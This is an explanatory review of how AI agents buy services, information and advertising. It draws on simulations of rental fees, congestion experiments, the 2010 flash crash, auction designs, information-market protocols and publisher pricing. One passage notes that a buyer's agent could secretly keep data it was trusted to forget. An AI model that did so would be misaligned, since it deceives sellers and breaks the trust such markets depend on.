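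People without an agent might lose even more. When a seller makes part of its profit from an avoidable fee, the customers who pay the fee subsidise those who avoid it. If assistants help many customers avoid the fee, theory predicts that sellers will raise the basic price, which everyone pays. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) tested this prediction in a simulated car rental market, where the language model Qwen3.8-27B played the renters and their assistants, and Gemma-4-31B played six competing sellers.

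Each rental had a daily rate of about $70 and two possible fees. Renters could avoid a refuelling charge of up to $15 only by filling the tank themselves. The contract also included an optional extra of up to $12, which an assistant could cancel online. Half of the 200 renters received an assistant, while a separate tenth never had one. Huang and Xiao ran copies of each market with and without assistants, and with fixed or adjustable seller terms. Comparing the copies showed how much of the assistants' benefit remained when sellers could change their terms.

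When sellers' terms were fixed, assistants that could cancel the extra themselves saved their users $13.70 a day. The saving fell to $8.70 after sellers adapted by cutting their fees and raising the daily rate by $4.40. The higher rate recovered about 55% of the fee revenue they had lost.

About $5.00 of the remaining saving came from lower bills, and the other $3.70 came from completed bookings. Renters without an assistant failed to get a car on about 15% of days and had to spend $120 on taxis, while those with one almost always got a car. The saving from completed bookings is closer to a true improvement in allocation, since lower bills mostly move money from sellers to renters.

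People without an assistant paid an average of $0.38 more a day, out of daily spending of about $100. The 95% confidence interval runs from a saving of $0.56 to an extra cost of $1.32, so the simulation showed no clear harm to them. A simpler version of the market, in which fixed rules replaced the language models, had predicted an extra cost of $3.60 a day. In the first ten markets, they paid $1.71 more a day, which suggested some harm, but in the next twenty they saved a small amount, indistinguishable from zero.

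The sellers' behaviour seems to matter more than the assistants'. In seven versions of the market, the effect on people without an assistant ranged from an extra cost of $5.60 to a saving of $4.70, and it tended to be worse where they had already been paying more in fees. Most of these results are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Sellers could also block the assistants directly by accepting cancellations only by phone, which cut the share of rentals on which an assistant got the extra cancelled in time from the usual 97% to 13%.

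The simulated renters read the contract on 82.5% of days, while online tracking studies find that between 0.1% and 1% of shoppers do so. Huang and Xiao set a test of realistic reading in advance, and both model families they tried failed it. Their findings therefore apply to customers who read the terms but often fail to act on them.

### Externalities and common demand

An externality is a cost or benefit of a purchase that falls on someone who is not party to it. Suppose an agent buys an hour of pumping from a shared reservoir, and the hour is worth $300 to the agent's principal but costs people downstream $400. The purchase causes a net loss of $100, yet it would go through in an auction because nobody bids on behalf of the people downstream.

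Agents could make congestion externalities much more common. An agent can send a hundred enquiries at almost no cost to its principal, but each one delays the supplier's replies to everyone else. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that this congestion cancels out the gains from cheaper search. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team of agents that share a daily allowance for a paid service. No agent has a reason to hold back, so the allowance runs out early and every task stalls, including those that needed little of it. Reid and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint can solve this, because agents that hold back lose out to those that don't. They recommend that the platform set prices or quotas.

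Crowding becomes harder to manage when agents tend to make the same choice at the same time. If *N* agents each request a service with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, the variance of total demand is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

If 1,000 agents each have a one-half probability of sending a request, average demand is 500 requests. If the agents decide independently, the standard deviation is about 16, so a service that can handle 550 requests would almost never overload. A correlation of 0.1 between the agents' decisions raises the standard deviation to about 159, and the same service would overload more than a third of the time.

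In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a small experiment on this problem. In each round, four agents separately decided whether to request a unit from a system that could serve only two. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit when there was room or stayed away when there wasn't, and otherwise lost one. Four agents flipping coins would overload the system in 31.25% of rounds. Agents running on smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and agents running on larger models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 72.5%.

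This does not establish that stronger models coordinate worse, because the runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts gave the agents and in how much randomness the set-up added. Personality had a large effect. In groups of three agents competing for one unit, optimistic agents overloaded the system in 89% of rounds and cautious ones in 25%, about the rate expected by chance. Agents' choices within these groups were only weakly correlated. The optimists overloaded the system mainly because each asked for the unit almost every time, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect of shared dispositions than of correlated choices.

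Similar demand among agents also leaves some resources idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents with the same correct information crowded onto the same options and left capacity unused elsewhere. Showing them how many agents they were competing with did not solve the problem.

Markets can work well even when individual traders make many errors. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment in which simulated traders bid at random, barred only from loss-making trades, and were still nearly as efficient as human traders. This result depends on the traders' errors being independent.

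Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which similar shopping agents might disrupt a market such as retail energy. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it at once. The surge leads the supplier to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest supplier, and the cycle repeats. The evidence from simulations is mixed. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) found that language-model sellers undercut one another until they were selling below cost. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that language-model traders followed the crowd less than people did in Federal Reserve experiments, but that models in another study copied analysts' ratings. It is unknown which tendency would dominate in a live market.

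### Fast trading and the 2010 flash crash

When automated traders respond to one another, a local shock can spread before anyone has time to correct it. The standard precedent is the flash crash in US financial markets on 6 May 2010. According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, traders were already nervous that day when a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so heavier trading made it sell faster even while the price was falling.

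The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, standing offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

The shock had already reached other markets. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, were buying the cheap futures and selling the corresponding shares and funds, which passed the selling pressure to the stock market. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner at the US futures regulator, says this caused widespread disruption "within minutes". Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many of these trades were for ordinary investors, some of whom had standing instructions to sell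 if the price fell. These investors sold at prices that reflected a brief shortage of buyers, and most securities were back to normal levels by 3:08.

Kirilenko and colleagues divided the firms that normally buy from sellers and resell to buyers into two groups, high-frequency traders and market makers. When prices fell, the high-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern, but the market makers did not. Together the two groups never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

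*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that a crash among AI agents, similar to the 2010 flash crash, could spill over into the wider economy. Agents could resell computing time quickly enough to cause a price spiral, but an hour with a toxicologist is much harder to resell, so the comparison fits expert advice less well. Reid and colleagues recommend a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade, along with circuit breakers that slow or pause a market when agents' actions become too closely correlated. The five-second trading pause during the 2010 crash suggests that even a very short interruption can help.

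### Auctions with equal budgets

The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, x402 handles payment, and ERC-8004, a draft standard, registers agents' identities on a blockchain. None of these open standards determines who gets a resource when several agents want it. Aldridge identifies this gap, which leaves the decision to each seller or marketplace.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power and datasets. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction with equal budgets to describe a fair distribution of resources. An outcome passes his envy test if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

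Suppose the hospital and the marketing firm each receive 100 tokens to spend on the toxicologist's hour or a block of advertising space, so the firm's greater wealth no longer matters. The hospital values the hour at $1,000 and the advertising at $50, while the firm values them at $300 and $400. If each item costs 60 tokens, neither buyer can afford both. The hospital's agent buys the hour, the firm's agent buys the advertising, and neither would want to swap.

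This works because the two buyers have different first choices. If the advertising were worth only $100 to the firm, both agents would bid all 100 tokens for the hour, and the loser would envy the winner unless it could spend its own tokens on something just as good. The envy test also checks only whether each buyer is content by its own standards, not how much the hour is worth to each, so an outcome can pass without creating the most value.

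Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge further problems. A more capable agent may bid more skilfully or make better use of what it wins. In Project Deal, everyone started with $100, and the people with the stronger model still did better. The scheme would also leave out people who have no agent or don't want one. Its designers would have to decide who counts as a user. Equal shares would give a hospital with thousands of patients no more than a firm with one employee, and anyone who registered several identities could collect several budgets. Budgets would not stay equal if users could buy tokens with ordinary money or accumulate them over many rounds.

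Some systems allocate resources without money. Aldridge cites kidney exchanges, in which patients with incompatible donors swap donors, and methods for assigning school places. For agents, she proposes matching buyers to products using a few reported preferences, such as how much each buyer values performance or design. This method can't satisfy everyone when all the buyers want the same product. In her example, three buyers rank three products identically, and every possible assignment leaves at least one buyer worse off than a random draw would on average.

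### Trading in batches

Most financial exchanges handle each order as it arrives, which rewards speed. A batch auction collects all the orders that arrive within a short interval and clears them together at a single price, so arriving a millisecond earlier brings no advantage. Aldridge explains that Eric Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions for stock exchanges to end a wasteful race in which every trading firm had to pay for speed just to keep up with its rivals. With batching, AI agents that want the same machine hour would bid against each other instead of racing to buy it at a fixed price. Batching might also help agents that tend to accept the first offer they receive, because they would see several offers at once.

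The main objection to batch auctions is that prices respond to news more slowly, because nobody can trade between auctions. There is some evidence from the Taiwan Stock Exchange. From 2010 to 2014, it shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5, and overall market quality improved. When it switched to continuous trading in 2020, trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, while price accuracy changed little for large ones. But faster traders captured more of the gains and individual investors in smaller companies lost more, which batching is meant to prevent.

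A review by the European Securities and Markets Authority found another weakness in European batch auctions. They depended on continuous markets to discover prices, because 99.9% of orders took their price from a reference set elsewhere. Aldridge's own simulation also ranks batch auctions below both ordinary exchanges and dark pools, which hide orders until they trade. She discloses an affiliation with a company developing a dark pool design.

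These costs matter less for many of the things that AI agents buy. A toxicologist can wait a minute for bids to arrive, and a seller of forecasts can serve every buyer. Batching seems most useful for computing time and other resources that only one buyer can use and that agents compete for at high speed. It does not correct for unequal budgets, so the marketing firm would still outbid the hospital. It also would not prevent many agents from suddenly wanting the same thing. If a thousand similar agents wanted the same machine in the same minute, a batch auction would give it to the highest bidder instead of the fastest, and the other 999 would still have to look elsewhere.

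## Buying information

Information can be copied, so agents that want the same dataset don't have to compete for it as they would for a machine. Information is hard to sell partly because a buyer cannot judge it without seeing it. Suppose a seller lets the farm cooperative's agent read an hourly forecast before paying. The agent then has no need to pay. If the seller withholds the forecast until the agent pays, the agent has to guess whether it is any good. Economists call this problem Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow, who described it in 1962.

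Schlegel and Sun (2025) explain in *Conditional Recall* that hiding information from buyers before they pay can drive out the best sellers. Suppose three reports are worth $30, $20 and $10 to a buyer and cost their sellers $24, $16 and $8 to produce. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most their average value, $20. The seller of the best report can't cover its costs at that price and leaves. The remaining reports are worth $15 on average, which is less than the second-best report cost to produce, so its seller leaves too. Only the worst report remains on sale, although all three were worth more than they cost. George Akerlof described the same process in 1970 as a "market for lemons", after the slang for bad used cars.

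Patents and confidentiality agreements let a seller show its information with some protection, but the legal costs are too high for a forecast that sells for a tenth of a cent. A seller can also release information in stages. *Paying to Know* gives an example, with invented prices, of an agent checking a used car. The agent pays £0.25 for a summary of the service history, then £1.50 for invoices and diagnostic codes, and puts £20 towards an independent inspection only if the car still looks sound. Small early payments limit how much the agent can lose on a bad source, but it still pays for each item before seeing it.

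### The Information Bazaar

Unlike a person, software can delete what it has read. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated market designed around this difference, called the Information Bazaar.

A buyer's agent posts a question and a spending limit on a public board. Sellers' agents search their own documents and reply with quotes, each containing the full text of a passage, its price and a score for how well it matches the question. The buyer's agent discards duplicates, and a ranking model selects three quotes from up to 50. A language model then reads those three passages with their prices and decides which to buy. The agent pays for the passages it accepts and immediately forgets the rest. It can ask follow-up questions based on what it has bought, then writes an answer for the buyer using only purchased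 passages.

Rahaman and colleagues stocked the market with passages from 725 research papers and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (70B). All three models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current agents can do. In one test, a model chose among three passages, one of which definitely answered the question. The table shows how its choices changed when it could read the passages instead of only the paper and section titles.

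| Model | Bought only the right passage | Bought the right passage and others | Bought only other passages | Bought nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | +18.3% | −13.1% | −6.7% | +3.6% |
| GPT-4 | +17.2% | +1.4% | −14.8% | −6.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | +4.8% | +3.8% | −3.5% | −6.7% |

Reading the passages helped all three models, but GPT-3.5 much less than the others. The models also made mistakes unrelated to hidden content. When two passages gave the same information in different words at the same price, GPT-3.5 avoided wasteful purchases only when prompted to write a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who opposed overspending. When one passage cost more, Llama 2 also made more errors. It tended to avoid very cheap passages too, perhaps because it took a low price as a sign of low quality. The order of the passages influenced all three models, GPT-4 the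 least.

Rahaman and colleagues then ran the whole market with Llama 2 as the buyer, giving it budgets of $10 to $200 in simulated money. A typical passage cost about $10. Agents with larger budgets produced better answers. For the same spending, agents that could inspect passages did better than agents that saw only titles, and the title-only agents' answers stopped improving after about $50. GPT-4 judged the answers, and in a sample of 50 judgements it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

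Some of the benefit of inspection may have come from the ranking model, which agents that saw only titles did not use. Sellers also had unusually little opportunity to be dishonest, because every passage came from a real research paper and sellers could not change their prices or write material to win over the buyer's agent.

Later tests have not filled the gap. *Paying to Know* reports that existing benchmarks for negotiating and purchasing agents do not include information as a good to buy on a budget. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) uses a newer model, GPT-5.1, but studies expert services, where a buyer may not be able to judge the advice even after buying it.

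### Making an agent forget

Sellers will allow inspection only if they trust the buyer's agent to forget what it rejects. The Information Bazaar controlled the agents' memory, so its sellers could rely on this. In an ordinary market, a buyer could secretly keep a copy.

Schlegel and Sun analyse forgetting as a move in a game. Game theorists usually assume that players have perfect recall, meaning that they never forget what they knew or did. Schlegel and Sun let a player choose to forget particular facts, after which it can no longer tell apart situations that those facts distinguished. The player can do this only once and can't recover the facts, but it remembers that it has forgotten something. The other players can see this too, which matters because secret forgetting would not reassure a seller.

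In one solution to Arrow's paradox, the buyer pays first, perhaps into escrow, and then inspects the information. If the buyer wants to keep the information, the seller keeps the money. Otherwise, the buyer must forget what it saw before getting a refund. With suitable payoffs this is an equilibrium, so neither side would gain by departing from it.

Even if an agent perfectly deletes the information it inspected, its decision not to buy can reveal something about that information. Suppose an agent will buy a report on a risky project only if the report predicts success. If the agent returns without the report, its principal can infer that the report predicts failure. The seller loses nothing if the principal was going to decline the project anyway, but the principal might be able to sell the tip to another investor.

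An operator can prove that its agent forgets by running it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor can issue cryptographic proof of which program is running, so a seller can check that the program deletes rejected material. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which this protection slowed AI models on Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%. But researchers have broken into such environments by measuring differences in timing or watching which parts of memory a program uses. Some people might go to that trouble to get a valuable private dataset, though few would for a cheap forecast.

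### Buying information about information

An agent can inspect what a seller is offering but not what the seller has left out. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. A claim offered for sale raises the buyer's estimate to 40%, but further context that the seller also knows would lower it to 20%.

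Suppose a project costs $30 and pays $100 if the event happens. At a probability of 10%, the buyer would decline it. After inspecting the claim, the buyer raises its estimate to 40% and expects to gain $10 from the project (0.4 × 100 − 30), so it would pay up to $10 for the claim. But given everything the seller knows, the probability is only 20%, so the project loses $10 on average. If the seller included the context, the buyer would decline the project and have no reason to pay for the claim or the context. The seller therefore earns more by leaving the context out, even though the buyer read the full claim before paying.

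The Recursive Inspection Protocol, which Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose, lets a buyer's agent use the market to help decide what to buy. The agent posts its question and receives offers. Before choosing among them, it posts a second question asking which are worth buying. Another seller might then offer context that helps the agent judge them. The agent can ask for help in judging that offer too, and so on down to a fixed depth. It makes the deepest purchases first and uses the information to decide on the offers one level up.

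The agent has to keep any information it buys while judging other information. In one of the paper's examples, a person can eat rice, raw legumes or boiled legumes. Boiled legumes are the healthiest choice, but raw ones are toxic. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another offers, as context, that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses the second fact only to judge the first and then discards it, the person will avoid legumes and eat rice. The protocol keeps both facts available for the final decision.

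Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no other protocol of the same kind gives a buyer a higher expected payoff, calculated before the buyer knows which offers it will receive. In protocols of this kind, each decision can draw on information bought to help with it, but not on offers the agent inspected and didn't buy. The proof assumes that the buyer updates its beliefs perfectly. The buyer may still regret paying for context that turned out to be unnecessary.

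The protocol works best when sellers can retrieve answers cheaply. It is less suitable when they have to do new research for each question, and it can't help if nobody offers the missing context. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for such a market, but they support the protocol with proofs and examples rather than trials with buyers.

### Pricing something that costs almost nothing to copy

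Even if buyers could judge information perfectly, it would be hard to price. Suppose a dataset costs $60 to compile and is worth $50, $30 and $10 to three agents. Extra copies cost almost nothing, so ideally all three would have it. At a price of $30, the first two buy it and the seller just covers its costs, but the third goes without, which wastes $10 of value. If the dataset were free, all three could use it, but the seller could not recover the $60.

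Sometimes no single price covers the cost of producing information. If the same dataset cost $70 to compile, it would still be worth producing, since its total value is $90. But a price of $50 would bring in $50, a price of $30 would bring in $60 and a price of $10 would bring in $30, so a seller limited to one price would not compile it.

The seller could serve everyone and cover its costs by charging each agent close to what the data is worth to that agent. But the seller would have to learn those values, which the agents have good reason to hide, and it would keep most of the benefit. Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah argue in *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* that web content is so varied that different kinds need different pricing rules as well as different prices.

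Subscriptions are another option. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) opposes charging every agent for every query. It argues that an agent should owe what the person it represents would owe, and proposes subscriptions that measure use in tokens. An unlimited subscription makes each extra page free to subscribers, so they never skip a useful page because of its price. But the fee still excludes some people, and subscribers with a token allowance have a reason to skip pages again when the allowance is nearly used up.

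### How publishers charge AI agents

Publishers currently have four main ways to charge AI companies, according to a guide from the advertising-software organisation Prebid, summarised in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026). They can charge for each page fetched by a crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically), charge for each use of their content, take a share of an AI product's revenue, or negotiate a contract.

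Payments for content vary widely. OpenAI's reported contract with News Corp is worth more than $250 million over five years. Pay Per Crawl, a service from the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, lets a site charge as little as $0.001 a page. At that price, a publisher would earn $1,000 from a million page fetches, minus a cut that Cloudflare does not disclose.

Cloudflare lets a site set a minimum price and a crawler set a maximum bid, as Semafor's *Cloudflare puts prices on AI scraping* (2026) reports. Pay Per Crawl was still in closed beta in November 2026, and Cloudflare had not named any crawler that paid. In July, Cloudflare also announced a Monetization Gateway. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, by Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, describes it as a way to charge through x402 for datasets and software tools as well as web pages. InfoQ (2026) reported that month that the gateway had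 only a waiting list, while Amazon's equivalent was already generally available.

Charging for each fetch is simple, and publishers can check the charges against their own server logs. But a crawler that stores a page pays once, however many answers it draws from the copy, so that page earns less than one the crawler fetches repeatedly and never uses. Conroy explains in *Making AI search smarter* that Cloudflare is therefore testing ways to pay publishers when their content is used. In one trial, the search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its results. In another, agents using You.com can buy a specific piece of premium content when they need it.

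Microsoft is trying something similar. Its *Building toward a sustainable content economy for the agentic web* describes a marketplace that will pay publishers according to the value their content delivers. Digiday reports that the marketplace's first customer was Microsoft's own Copilot, that its pilot publishers include the Associated Press and Condé Nast, and that Microsoft is still testing prices.

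Automated traffic is much better documented than payment for it. TollBit, a company that runs paywalls for bots, counted more than 22 billion AI scrapes in the first half of 2026. Its *Monetize AI companies that scrape your website for free* says that TollBit directed more than 2.6 billion bots to its paywall, but not how many paid. In April, when TollBit's software was on more than 7,000 sites, a co-founder said that income from bots was "not going to make their year" for publishers (Tobitt, 2026, *Publishers urged to embrace future where bot readers provide majority of revenue*).

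Much of this traffic does not come from agents working on a task. InfoQ cites Cloudflare data showing that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were for training AI models. Agents have paid for content in isolated cases. *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes Claude paying a penny to read a page. This shows that the technology works, but not that there is much demand.

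The price may not be the main obstacle. TollBit (2026) says that advanced scraping services, which collect pages without the publisher's permission, charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages, about 22 times Cloudflare's minimum price. TollBit sells licensed access, so it has an interest in making scraping look expensive, and its figure is an upper limit.

Publishers can charge more for content that is hard to replace. Another TollBit co-founder told Tobitt that unique, fresh or paywalled material earns a premium, as does material from well-known publishers. Local news and specialist industry reports do well for this reason. If ten publishers cover the same political story, an agent may need only four or five of their articles, and competition can push the price down towards the cost of supplying a copy.

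### Waste, leaks and exclusive purchases

When sellers charge per page, they earn as much from a worthless page as from a good one at the same price, so they have a reason to produce cheap text for agents. Bandara and colleagues warn of a loop in which agents read AI-written material and use it to produce more, moving further from human sources each time. Their warning is about what could happen and is not based on measurements of paid markets.

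Publishers already create material specifically for agents. The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026) reports that since July TIME has shown advertisements to about 70 AI agents on machine-readable versions of its pages. The advertisements consist of facts the advertiser has verified and are labelled as sponsored. The AI search company Perplexity, which licenses TIME's content, called them deceptive. The dispute does not show that the advertisements are inaccurate or that they have changed what any agent bought.

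Agents may also pay repeatedly for the same facts. Conroy reports that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that have not changed since the last visit. This is direct evidence of wasteful crawling, but it doesn't show that agents would be as wasteful when they have to pay. The evidence on purchases comes only from simulations, such as the test in which GPT-3.5 was offered the same information twice. *Paying to Know* adds that an agent might buy a fact that its underlying model already knows. Cloudflare is studying whether it can tell crawlers when a page has not changed, so that they can skip the visit.

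Buying information can reveal a buyer's plans. In the Information Bazaar, every seller could see the buyer's question and maximum budget before making an offer. Some real services share similar information afterwards. For example, publishers in Cloudflare's trial with Ceramic.ai can see the most common queries that lead to their content. This helps them decide what to produce, but even a few queries on a specialised topic might show what a company is working on.

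*Paying to Know* predicts that sellers will use such clues to set prices. In its used-car example, a seller can tell that an agent is a serious buyer if it has already spent £3 to £5 on checks. There is no evidence yet that sellers of data do this to AI agents, but Schlegel and Sun analyse a simple case of what might happen if they did. Suppose an agent wants a data feed on two successive days, and the feed is worth the same to it on both. The seller knows only that this value is between $0 and $1, with every amount equally likely.

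A seller that remembers its customers charges 30 cents on the first day. If the agent buys, the seller raises the price to 60 cents on the second day; otherwise it keeps the price at 30 cents. An agent that values the feed at less than 60 cents waits, because buying on the first day would price it out on the second and leave it no better off overall. The seller earns an average of 45 cents over the two days. If it could credibly forget its customers, it would charge 50 cents each day and earn an average of 50 cents over the two days.

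The buyer gains an average of 32.5 cents against the seller that remembers, compared with 25 cents against the one that doesn't. But this depends on the agent expecting the price rise and being willing to wait. An agent that buys whenever the price is below what the item is worth to it would show the seller how much to charge and get nothing in return.

A buyer may also pay to keep information from its rivals. Suppose a report is worth $20 to each of two competing firms, and the first firm would gain another $25 if the second did not have it. The seller could earn at most $40 by selling to both firms, but up to $45 by selling only to the first. If the extra $25 comes from customers the second firm loses, it is only a transfer between the firms. The exclusive sale then wastes the $20 of value the second firm would have got from a copy, which costs almost nothing to make.

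Forgetting could make such deals easier to enforce. Schlegel and Sun point out that a buyer could require the seller to forget the information too, so that the seller can't sell it again. This possibility comes from their model, not from any observed purchase by an AI agent. Forgetting would help little with information that another seller could produce independently, such as a weather forecast.

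## Buying human attention

Websites and broadcasters sell their audiences' attention as advertising space, mostly through automated auctions that set a price for each slot. But the attention of a particular person, such as a manager whom five agents want to question at once, usually has no price.

### How automated bidders set their bids

An advertiser may enter thousands of auctions an hour, far too many for a person to handle. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, describes the usual solution. The advertiser states a goal and some limits, and a program called an autobidder turns them into a bid for each advertising slot. It estimates a slot's value from the chance that a viewer will click on the advertisement and then buy something.

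An autobidder often maximises the total value of the slots it wins, not the profit, within two limits:

total spending ≤ *B*

total value ≥ *τ* × total spending

Here *B* is the budget and *τ* is the minimum return on each dollar. In a second-price auction, the best strategy is to multiply every value by the same factor. Suppose an advertiser has $12 to spend on four slots:

| Slot | Value to the advertiser | Highest rival bid | Bid at full value | Bid at 0.7 of value |
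|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | $12 | $10 | $12 | $8.40 |
| Noon | $12 | $4 | $12 | $8.40 |
| Afternoon | $8 | $5 | $8 | $5.60 |
| Evening | $6 | $3 | $6 | $4.20 |

If the advertiser bids full value, it wins the morning slot, worth $12, for $10 and can't afford any of the others. If it bids 0.7 times each slot's value, it loses the morning slot but wins the other three, worth $26 in total, for $12. The lower bids help because they lose every slot that costs more than 70 cents per dollar of value. If the advertiser also required $2.50 of value per dollar spent, these three slots would fall short, at about $2.17. Lowering the factor to 0.6 would drop the afternoon slot and raise the return to about $2.57.

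An autobidder doesn't know the day's prices in advance, so it has to adjust the factor as it goes, which is called pacing. Under one rule in the survey, a bidder that maximises profit within a budget bids *v*/(1 + *α*). The number *α* starts at zero, rises after an auction that costs more than the budget allows per auction on average, and falls after one that costs less.

Suppose the budget is $10 for 100 auctions, or 10 cents each. Every slot is worth 40 cents and the best rival always bids 30 cents. The first bid of 40 cents wins and costs 30, which is 20 cents over the budget for one auction. If *α* changes by 0.01 for each cent of difference, it rises to 0.2 and the next bid is 33 cents. That wins too, so *α* rises to 0.4, and the third bid, 29 cents, loses. The autobidder soon settles at winning one auction in three, which costs 10 cents per auction on average. At a constant price, this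 wins no more slots than spending the whole budget at the start. Pacing helps when prices vary, because the autobidder still has money when a cheap slot comes up.

Using a single factor is not generally the best strategy in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. Google's ad exchange switched to first-price auctions in 2019, so the single-factor rule does not describe all of the market.

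### How much value automated bidding can waste

Bidders that maximise value can win slots that other bidders would use better. Suppose a hotel and an airline each require at least a dollar of value per dollar spent. The first slot is worth $11 to the hotel and $100 to the airline. The second is worth $90 to the hotel and nothing to the airline. The best allocation gives the first slot to the airline and the second to the hotel, for a total value of $190.

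The hotel gets the second slot free because nobody else wants it, so it can afford to overpay for the first, which is worth $11 to it. If it multiplies its values by 10, it bids $110 and wins the first slot at the airline's bid of $100. A bidder that maximised profit would never pay that much, but the hotel still meets its target because it gets $101 of value from the two slots for $100 of spending. The airline would have to pay $110 to win back a slot worth $100 to it. Total value falls to $101, about 53% of the best possible.

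This is a version of an example in *Autobidding with Constraints* by Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), which can bring the total value as close to half the optimum as one likes. They also proved that it can't fall below half. The proof is easiest to follow when every bidder's only constraint is a return target of one dollar of value per dollar spent. Each bidder can then safely bid at least its value, so whoever takes a slot from its best user pays at least what the slot was worth to that user. Total payments can't exceed the total value bidders receive, so the misplaced slots were worth no more to their best users than the value the whole market produces. The optimum is therefore at most twice the value the market produces.

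The result assumes that every advertiser uses an optimal autobidder, that value estimates are correct, that each auction is second-price with one slot, and that the market is in equilibrium. It measures the outcome by liquid welfare, so it does not show how well the market serves advertisers with valuable uses but little money. The bound is a theoretical worst case, not an estimate of losses in real advertising markets.

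Later work improves the guarantee mainly by giving the auctioneer more information. According to the 2024 survey, a platform that knows each value to within 20%, and never overestimates it, can raise the guarantee from 50% to about 90% by setting minimum prices and adding a boost to each bid. Without such information, choosing the winner partly at random raises it to about 56% when there are two bidders. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case as open. It also proves that deciding whether a market has an equilibrium even slightly better than half is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can do this for every market, which limits how far a platform could steer bidders towards good outcomes.

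Some autobidders never settle into equilibrium, and even three can cycle indefinitely, but the survey reports that the one-half guarantee still holds for some common learning rules. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) studies advertisers who choose their instructions strategically. If advertisers can declare budgets, half the optimum is still guaranteed in equilibria without randomised choices. If they can state only a value per click or a return target, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

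### What general-purpose agents buy

Advertising auctions have to finish within a tenth of a second, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining agentic AI*. That leaves little time for a language model to deliberate, so general-purpose agents mostly plan campaigns and set budgets, and leave the bidding to an autobidder. In *HOBA* (2026), for example, a language model reviews a campaign every hour and sets limits, and faster software chooses the bids within them.

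According to *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (Bhavin M., 2026), Google, Meta, Amazon, TikTok, Microsoft, Snapchat and X offer official connections that let agents use their ad platforms. X opened its connection in August with 23 tools (PPC Land, *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools*, 2026), and X's documentation now lists 74. An agent such as Claude Code can use these tools to choose an audience, create a campaign and read the results.

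X and Meta both create new campaigns in a paused state, so no money is spent until someone activates them. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because, according to Meta's *Ad creation and management* (2026), the agent can call a tool to activate campaigns, and the user's own AI software, not Meta, asks for confirmation. On X, a principal can prevent all spending by giving the agent read-only access.

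Rijo finds that nearly all advertising agents still leave the decision to a person, either recommending an action or waiting for approval before taking it. The advertising group WPP has tested a buyer agent with Disney, Netflix and other media companies, according to MediaPost's *WPP Media Unveils Prototype For New 'Buyer Agent' Standard* (2026). But two groups are promoting rival standards for such deals, and MediaPost's *What Happened To Agentic Media Buying?* (2026) attributes slow adoption to a dispute over standards.

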